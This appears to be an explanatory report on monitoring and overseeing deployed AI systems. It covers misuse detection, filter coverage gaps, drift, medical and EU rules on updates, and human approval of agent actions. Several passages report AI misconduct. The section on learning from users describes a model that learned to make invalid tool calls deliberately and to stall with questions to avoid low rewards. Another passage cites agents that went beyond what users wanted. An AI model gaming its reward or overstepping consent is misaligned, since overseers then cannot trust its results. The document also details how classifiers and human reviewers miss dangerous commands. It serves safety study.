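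In other reports, the operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), they also told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

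The operators also took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to find evidence of each success elsewhere. At least some of the campaign's false claims had spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. This was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in category 5.

The Iranian campaign was simpler. Its operators used false names to offer small and medium-sized publications articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. One outlet that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. The comments the operators generated for social media got few views or replies.

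OpenAI banned both groups and gave information to the authorities. It did not identify who ran the Iranian campaign. It found signs linking the Russian one to Politology, a network with roots in the organisation of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, but could not establish that the same people were responsible. Lautman adds that other researchers had found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude, though they did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

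The investigation exposed two campaigns that checks on individual messages could easily have missed, but it came late. The earliest Iranian article dated from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. The bans also removed only access to ChatGPT, so the Russian operators could still employ researchers and send false emails.

### Graded access

Blocking every suspicious request would also stop many honest users, so some developers limit what different people can do with the same technology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A student with a harmless question about viruses could still get an answer, while someone planning an attack would lose access to the strongest model for that request. False alarms do less harm this way, so the developer can set a lower threshold for flagging requests.

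A weaker answer may be useless to a professional who tests networks for security holes. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer limits.

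Vetting users can give a developer information that is missing from their requests. A hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask how to exploit the same flaw, but only the security team can show that it is responsible for the hospital's computers. A vetted organisation may still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, so the developer has to keep monitoring accounts with wider access. Failing to detect misuse on those accounts could be more serious because the user faces fewer restrictions.

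### The contractors whom the filters did not cover

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological-weapons filters had not covered the contractors who help train its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Between May 2025 and April 2026 they generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

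The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking on these platforms and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

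Once it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure;
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers;
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

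That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about red-teaming, where a malicious contractor would have had the best excuse for asking dangerous questions. If ten of the 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43% chance of including none of them. The review would also have missed any malicious transcript that Sonnet 5 didn't flag, since staff read only the flagged ones.

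A developer has to measure a classifier's coverage, meaning the share of traffic it runs on, separately from its accuracy. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks but does not run on a channel that carries 5% of all traffic. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, the system catches about 90% of them (0.95 × 0.95). If attackers find the unprotected channel and use only that, the system catches none of their requests. More thorough testing on the protected channels would not reveal either problem.

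A developer can measure coverage by comparing the number of exchanges on each channel with the number its classifiers scored. In this case, the numbers would have been 133 million and zero. The developer can also regularly test every channel with a request that should trigger the filter. These checks take little effort, but they require a complete list of channels. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

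Anthropic has since revised its February assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's account, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The company also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

Anthropic had already confirmed another failure among contractors in April, after a tip from outside. A few of them had obtained an access key and used models they were not supposed to have. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

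### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers look for harms that somebody has already thought of. To discover new kinds of misuse, a developer needs to know what people are doing with its models, but letting staff browse private conversations would be a serious intrusion. Privacy-preserving usage analysis offers a compromise. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, works roughly as follows:

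1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description.
4. The system removes groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Anthropic's Clio tool shows staff what share of conversations concerned a topic, such as product descriptions for online shops, without showing them what any shop owner wrote. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed the scheme.

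The analysis can also help to check classifiers. If the classifiers flagged few conversations in a group that looks harmful, they may be missing that kind of misuse. The analysis is much less useful for finding a lone attacker, because the rule that removes small groups to protect individuals also removes the attacker's conversations. It does not offer complete privacy either, since a model still processes every conversation in the sample and a summary may keep a detail that identifies someone.

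### The objection to mass review

A misuse classifier checks everyone's messages, although most users have done nothing wrong. Police, by contrast, normally need a reason to suspect someone before they search that person's letters. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, legal trouble and politics. If they think a company may pass their questions to the authorities, some will stop asking, including people who need help. Governments could also repurpose the system later. One that wanted to find protest organisers would not need a new surveillance network if it could make a developer add a category to an existing classifier.

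Developers can answer that software reveals nothing to anyone if it scores a message and discards the result. This is a good defence of a classifier that only blocks dangerous requests, but not of systems that keep a history of each account, let staff read flagged conversations and send information to governments. Because harmful use is rare, many of the conversations staff read will be those of innocent people.

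The objection is especially awkward for influence operations, because the opinions they promote are often legal. OpenAI defines these operations by deception about who is behind them, so in principle it does not matter whether a user criticises or supports Ukraine. But investigators have to read a lot of political writing to find the deception. Publishing the results can also affect people who did nothing wrong, such as the Latin American researchers who had worked for the Social Research Center in good faith.

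The case for checking all traffic is strongest for a few severe harms that a developer can define narrowly, such as biological weapons and child sexual abuse. For broader categories, developers could limit how long they keep account histories, require a second person to approve access to conversations, and let users appeal bans. Publishing the number of innocent users whose conversations staff had read would help outsiders judge the loss of privacy, which a count of banned accounts does not measure.

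### Models on other people's machines

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately, where these methods don't work. The developer receives no requests to classify and has no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals, and the developer cannot recall their copies. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor how customers use it, but anyone who wants to avoid this can run the model at home.

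This is already a practical problem in cybersecurity. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised security tests that runs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC identified Artex as the framework getting the most attention and named five others. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

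Unlike requests to open models, requests from a reseller's customers still reach the developer, so classifiers can check them. But many unrelated people may be using one account, in which case the account's history mixes their activities together. If the developer bans the account, the reseller may just open another.

Some attackers leave evidence with an AI developer. Bot Mutiny mentions one who used Artex and Claude agents against South Korean banks. Researchers found the attacker's Claude Code session histories in folders left open on the internet. Anthropic could in principle have detected the part of the attack that ran on its models. If the attacker had used only a local model, the banks and the researchers would have had to find everything themselves.

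With open models, the intended victims must therefore do much of the detection. According to the NCSC, the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting were not new, and established security practices would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks also search noisily, so defenders can detect them easily, though the agency warned that this might change if future versions emphasize stealth more.

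## Systems that change after release

A test describes a system at one moment. Suppose a shop owner tests an AI agent in January. By June, the agent may run on a newer model, have six months of stored notes and access to a payment account, and serve customers who write in German. How much the owner can still rely on the January results depends on what has changed, and the owner may not know about every change.

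### How a released system changes

Developers replace their models often. Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI agents, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and followed it with Composer 2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. A business that builds on another company's model may receive the new version automatically or have to switch when the developer withdraws the old one.

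An agent can also change while its model stays the same, by accumulating memory or revising its own instructions. Reports that an agent "learned" on the job may mean only that its memory or instructions changed. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* describes CL-Bench, a test of continual learning. Its first version evaluated saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updated weights.

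An agent's surroundings also change. Someone connects it to a new tool, or a product built for engineers becomes popular with schoolchildren. Even if the model and its memory are unchanged, the agent can now do harm that no earlier test covered.

Finally, the developer could keep updating the weights with data from use. Of these changes, this one most resembles human learning, and few products are known to do it.

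### Which products learn from their users

Cursor has published the clearest account. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company describes a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, which are scores for what the model did.
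3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights to earn higher rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, looking for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

Other commercial examples have a narrower purpose. ZenML, a software vendor, reports that Shopify has an agent that writes database queries and is trained on its own production experience, and that it matches or beats frontier models at 96% lower cost. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported in June that MVTec, which makes software for industrial cameras, had introduced a continual-learning feature for production lines that change.

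Continual weight updates have moved from research into commercial use but are not yet the norm. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that accumulate logs and documents but are often no better after 500 days than on the first day. For most users in 2026, changes are more likely to come from a new model version or a growing memory.

### Why an earlier test loses value

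Some of the old evidence is still valid after each change. If the owner connects a new tool, tests of the agent's spelling still hold, but tests of what it can damage do not. New weights leave less evidence that can be relied on, because a small adjustment to billions of numbers can affect behaviour unrelated to the reason for the update.

When a model is updated, it can get better at new cases and worse at old ones, an effect known as forgetting. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied this using five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Models had to learn each new configuration while the older ones stayed in operation, and the machines produced too much data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed to prevent forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared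 with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who tested an updated model only on the newest configurations would not see the forgetting.

Small risks also add up when updates are frequent. A new version every five hours comes to about 1,750 a year. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be 83%. The tests also have to be quick, since a three-week safety evaluation cannot be completed before each release when there are several a day.

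### What drift means

Engineers use "drift" for several changes that call for different checks. Suppose the shop's agent also answers requests for refunds.

- **Input drift** is a change in what the system receives. The shop starts selling in Germany, and a third of the requests now arrive in German.
- **Behaviour drift** is a change in what the system does with the same input. After a model update, the agent grants a refund that it would previously have passed to the owner.
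- **Relation drift**, usually called concept drift, is a change in which behaviour is right for a given input. The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, so a request that deserved a refund last month should now get a refusal.

Input drift, such as a shift to requests in German, may do no harm if the agent's German is good. Relation drift can do a lot of harm even when the requests and the agent's answers look normal.

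### An alarm for a rising error rate

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and normally gets 2% of them wrong. One day the true error rate rises to 3%. The owner would struggle to see this in the daily figures, because chance alone often moves the error count from 20 to 15 or 25.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects a small rise by adding up the evidence from several days:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

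Here xₜ is the error rate on day t, μ₀ is the normal rate, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the alarm threshold. The sum starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a long run of good days does not build up credit that would hide a later problem. With μ₀ = 2, k = 0.5 and h = 2, all in percentage points, the calculation goes like this if every day's rate is exactly the true one:

| Day | Error rate | Added to the sum | Sum | Alarm? |
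|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 3% | +0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 3% | +0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 3% | +0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 4 | 3% | +0.5 | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 3% | +0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

On day 4 the sum equals the threshold without exceeding it. Real rates vary from day to day, so the alarm will often come on day 4 and sometimes on day 6 or later. By day 5 the agent has made about 50 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

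A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. With h = 2, false alarms would be about a century apart if the requests were independent. With h = 1, the alarm would come after about three days, and a false one would occur roughly every 18 months. Most owners would accept that, but a company running 500 such alarms would get nearly one false alarm a day and would probably choose the higher threshold.

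The allowance k determines which changes the method finds quickly. A rise from 2% to 2.4% is smaller than the allowance, so the sum would tend to fall back towards zero, and the alarm would take about ten weeks on average to go off. Engineers usually set k to half the smallest rise they want to catch.

Adding up results across days detects a rise much faster than judging each day separately. A rule that raised an alarm on any single day above 4% would produce false alarms about as rarely as the sum with h = 2, but would take about a month to detect the rise to 3%.

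All these figures are optimistic for a real shop. Requests come in clusters, for example after a faulty delivery, which makes false alarms more common than the calculation suggests.

### When nobody knows the right answers

The method requires data on which answers were wrong. The owner may learn of a wrong refund only when the accounts close at the end of the month, so an alarm that needs five days of data would come weeks late. In other work, such as advice to a stranger, nobody ever finds out whether the answer was wrong.

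One solution is to have people check a random sample, but small samples are noisy. With 50 checked requests a day, three errors in one day would be enough to trip the alarm above. At the normal error rate, this would cause a false alarm about every 13 days. The owner would have to pool a week or more of results or raise the threshold, and either would delay the alarm.

Another solution is to monitor the inputs and outputs without checking whether the outputs are correct. Software can compare this week's requests with last month's, or track the share of requests that end in a refund. This works immediately and doesn't require a set of correct answers. It can detect that German customers have started arriving, but not whether the agent serves them badly. It also misses relation drift completely if the requests look the same.

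Developers also use indirect signs of good work. Cursor measures whether an agent's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. These signs become less reliable when the developer also trains the model on them. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits.

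Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with than simulated tests do, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This holds when the cheating annoys users or shows up in another measure. Developers would still benefit from keeping a few measures out of training, so that at least some of the evidence comes from numbers the model hasn't learned to improve.

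### Deciding when to test again

A fixed test set is a collection of inputs with known answers that the developer runs on every version. Because the inputs never change, any difference in the results comes from the system, apart from random variation in its answers. Fixed tests are therefore good at finding behaviour drift but useless for finding the other two kinds. Last year's refund test, for example, would still mark a 20-day-old purchase as refundable. Developers therefore need to add new cases without dropping the old ones, and keep both out of the training data.

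Testers should compare each version with the original as well as with the version before it. If the test allows each update to be up to 0.2 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, ten updates can reduce accuracy by two points without any of them failing the test.

Staged release lets a developer test a new version on a small share of users first. Cursor ran such a test on Composer 1.5 and found the updated model more useful. Agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and delays fell by 10.3%. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If a version fails badly in one session in 10,000 and the first stage covers 10,000 sessions, there is a 37% chance that no such failure occurs before the version goes to everyone.

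Investigators need to know which version of a system took each action. For an agent with a memory, the record should include a copy or fingerprint of the memory, the instructions and the list of tools, in addition to the model's version number. A developer that finds a fault can then identify the affected work and go back to an earlier version if it has kept one.

These records make it possible to set retesting triggers in advance, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether a change matters.

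| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or new weights | The full fixed test set, plus safety tests in proportion to the risk |
| Memory reaches a set size, or someone imports another agent's memory | The tasks on which the agent uses its memory |
| New tool or wider permissions | What the agent could damage with them, before it gets access |
| Alarm for input drift | A fresh sample of real cases, checked by people |
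| New rules or policies | The answer key, and then the system |
| A fixed date | Everything, in case the other triggers missed something |

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

Medical regulators met this problem early, because a company that had to seek new approval for every significant update might leave an outdated model in hospitals. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve future changes along with the device. The company submits a predetermined change control plan and, once the FDA approves it, can make the changes in the plan without seeking approval again.

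The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what such a plan should contain. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each change, specific enough for the company to test;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating the result and releasing the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

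The protocol must set its pass marks in advance. If a retrained model fails one because of the change itself, the company must record the failure and not implement the update. Under the guidance, the company should also state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift, and whether it has a plan for going back to an earlier version. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

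One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this but needs a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

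In another example, a company makes a planned improvement to ventilator software but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. It too would need a new application, because a change has to follow the planned method as well as achieve the planned result. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from its approved plan can face seizure of the device or a court order.

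Plans may include updates that software makes without a person reviewing each one. The FDA says it will consider these, and suggests that companies set firm limits on how far the updates can go. Such limits are much easier to write for software that gives one kind of warning than for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

### How well monitoring of medical AI works

In its guidance, the FDA expects companies to monitor safety and performance after each update, but hospital experience suggests that problems can go unmeasured for a long time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.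 It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the researchers and Epic defined sepsis, so it is not a reliable measure of drift.

The same hospital switched the model off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) explains that COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the model to produce false alerts. Staff would have been much more likely to miss the problem if the model had stopped issuing alerts instead of flooding them with false ones.

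Automatic checks of the inputs might have helped. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested several on chest X-rays from before and during the pandemic. Tracking a model's accuracy was a poor way to detect that the patients had changed. Checking the images directly could work, but how well it worked depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients were in the sample. A small clinic might therefore wait much longer for a warning than a large hospital.

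National reporting has not filled the gap. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's database of harmful events for about 950 AI devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Such databases work for distinct failures, such as a broken pump, but a gradual rise in missed diagnoses may never produce an event that anyone would think to report. There is fairly good evidence that change control plans can control a company's intended updates, but much weaker evidence that anyone reliably catches unintended changes.

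### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act requires a new check when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". The amended Article 3, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

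A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Systems that continue to learn get an exception much like the American one. Under Article 43(4), quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

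Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs feed into its later inputs. For example, a lender's model might wrongly reject applicants from one district. The lender never learns that they would have repaid, so the next round of training data contains no evidence of the mistake. Providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and take measures against any that remain.

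Providers have a separate legal duty to monitor their systems after sale. Article 72, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies. The European Commission's *Recital 155* calls this key to handling the risks of systems that keep learning. The amended Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan, according to *Article 72*, a guide to the provision. Publication on that date would leave providers of stand-alone systems three months to use the template. The Commission has also been preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list published by IPEX, an information exchange between EU parliaments.

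| | US change control plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Medical devices that use AI | High-risk systems in many fields |
| Who checks the planned changes | The FDA, before the device goes on sale | Often the provider itself, depending on the type of system |
| Detail required | Specific changes, test methods and pass marks | Changes "pre-determined" and documented |
| An unplanned change | Usually needs a new application if it is significant | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or alters the purpose |

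The American plans are stricter about evidence because an outside reviewer sees the pass marks before the company knows its results. The European rules cover many more systems, but the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe a pre-determined change. A provider that assesses its own recruitment tool could write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and treat almost any update as planned. If regulators accepted that, the exception would cover most of the changes the rule is meant to catch.

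Neither design fits easily with products built on another company's model. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, may rent its model from a developer that can replace it on a few weeks' notice. The provider cannot plan in detail for a model that does not exist yet. It can insist on a fixed version, run its own test set before switching, and document both steps, but it still depends on the developer to keep the old version available long enough.

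## What human reviewers can notice

Most of the checks described so far end with a person who reads a flagged transcript, marks a sample of refunds or clicks "approve". That person will also miss some problems, and how many depends on their skill, how much they have to review, what the screen shows them, and whether raising an alarm gets them into trouble.

### Before, during or after

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, supervise the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or review the work afterwards.

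Approving every action gives the reviewer a chance to stop any mistake, but it takes a lot of time. If an agent asks for approval 200 times in a session and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the checks would take 100 minutes. If the shop owner clicked "approve" after four seconds each time, as they did with the email to Dana Roth, they would finish in about 13 minutes, probably without understanding many of the actions they approved.

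A supervisor can save their attention for the moments that seem to matter. But most of the time nothing goes wrong, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are bad at staying alert while they watch. The supervisor also has to step in before the harm happens.

A reviewer who checks the work afterwards has time and can see the whole result. But, as with offline monitoring, the review comes too late to stop an irreversible action. Programmers partly avoid this problem with pull requests. The agent makes its changes in a separate copy of the code, and nobody merges them into the shared code until a reviewer approves.

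Reviewers who look at one case at a time can't see some problems. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that detects bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient, but only someone with weeks of results can see that the tool is getting worse. They recommend separate layers of oversight for single outputs, for the system's performance over time, and for compliance with laws and contracts. Reviewers at each layer need a way to pass problems to the others.

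### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine philosophy, psychology, law and computer science to work out when a reviewer actually reduces risk. They set four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them no power.
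- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** They can decide what to do and then do it. An exhausted reviewer may lack this, and so may one whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk. A racist admissions officer could use the power to override a system to make its decisions worse.

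All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the task. They are useful for working out what went wrong. If the approval screen showed only Dana Roth's name, the shop owner had the power to refuse and every reason to want the right supplier, but lacked epistemic access. A screen showing that there were two Danas would help much more than telling the owner to be more careful.

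Working conditions can make reviewers less effective even when they seem to meet all four requirements. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people whom the system ranked lower. Making reviewers answer for their decisions can also weaken oversight, because someone who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through to avoid the paperwork.

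In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set conditions for human control that apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, because many governments wanted to keep "meaningful human control" over them but had no detailed account of what it was. In their view, a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on does not have control, even though that person is in the loop.

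Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Reviewers can check this by asking what the system would have done if the reasons or facts had been different. One image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A shop's agent fails the same test if it keeps granting refunds under the old return period after the owner shortens it.

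The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the outcome lead back to at least one person who properly understood the system and their own part in it. That person need not be the one at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. A pilot may be blameless if engineers built a cockpit in which nobody could have avoided the collision.

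A system could be under meaningful human control without anyone approving its individual actions, if its designers built it to respond to the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count when an owner, a customer and a developer want different things. They also accept that a system under full human control can serve bad ends.

### Ability and willingness to raise an alarm

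A reviewer who misses many problems may be unable to recognise them or unwilling to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues use it in their framework. On this account, a reviewer collects clues that something is wrong and raises an alarm once the evidence passes a personal threshold. The measure of ability is:

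d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the reviewer's recall and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that evidence from harmless cases and evidence from bad cases follow bell curves of the same width, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0.

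A reviewer with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. Suppose the reviewer then becomes less willing to raise an alarm, perhaps because a manager complained about delays. Recall can fall to 60% with no loss of ability. If d′ is still 2.1, the false-alarm rate also falls, to about 3%. The table compares this change with a real loss of ability, using 1,000 cases of which 20 are bad.

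| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | Bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 16 | 98 |
| Less willing to raise an alarm | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 12 | 30 |
| Less able to recognise bad cases | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 12 | 98 |

The reluctant reviewer's four extra misses would not appear in any report unless someone found them another way. A manager who looked only at the alarms would think the reviewer had improved, because the share of correct alarms rises from 14% to 29%.

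The remedies also differ. A reluctant reviewer needs to be able to raise alarms easily and without blame. A reviewer who cannot recognise bad cases needs better information, more training or fewer cases. Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether the relevant clues are available, whether the reviewer notices them, and whether the reviewer interprets them correctly. Paying closer attention will not help if the clues are missing from the screen.

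### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on approving an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

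Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that checks an agent's actions in place of the user. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Running both checks in sequence would have added very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands (about 5%) that the classifier missed. This suggests that commands that were hard for the classifier to catch were also hard for people.

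Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, but the drop is consistent with fatigue or habit.

A rough comparison with ordinary users suggests that most testers did not notice the danger, rather than noticing it and being reluctant to say no. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, but it reports that ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers had rejected harmless prompts at that rate, their d′ would have been about 0.8. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.1 would have had recall as low as theirs only if they rejected fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000. The comparison is rough because users also reject prompts when they have changed their minds.

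Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for many users, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in someone else's test environment, and might have taken more care with their own files. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

The classifier's 89% also doesn't apply to every kind of danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure. Someone who really does check each command could be less safe after switching to auto mode.

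### How people approve in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is a better clue to how carefully they review. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, while the effect of a command can be much harder to work out.

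Many users have stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude not to ask again about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the permission prompt had not given the user enough information to decide sensibly. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

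The reasons people interrupt Claude Code partly support Anthropic's view that experienced users have moved from approving actions to supervising. In a sample of 500,000 cases, which Claude sorted, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention, but mostly to getting the work done, so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that they would catch a rare dangerous action. Part of the shift to supervising may also come from Claude Code's default settings, which required new users to approve each action.

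Reviewers can also have good reason to intervene less often. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

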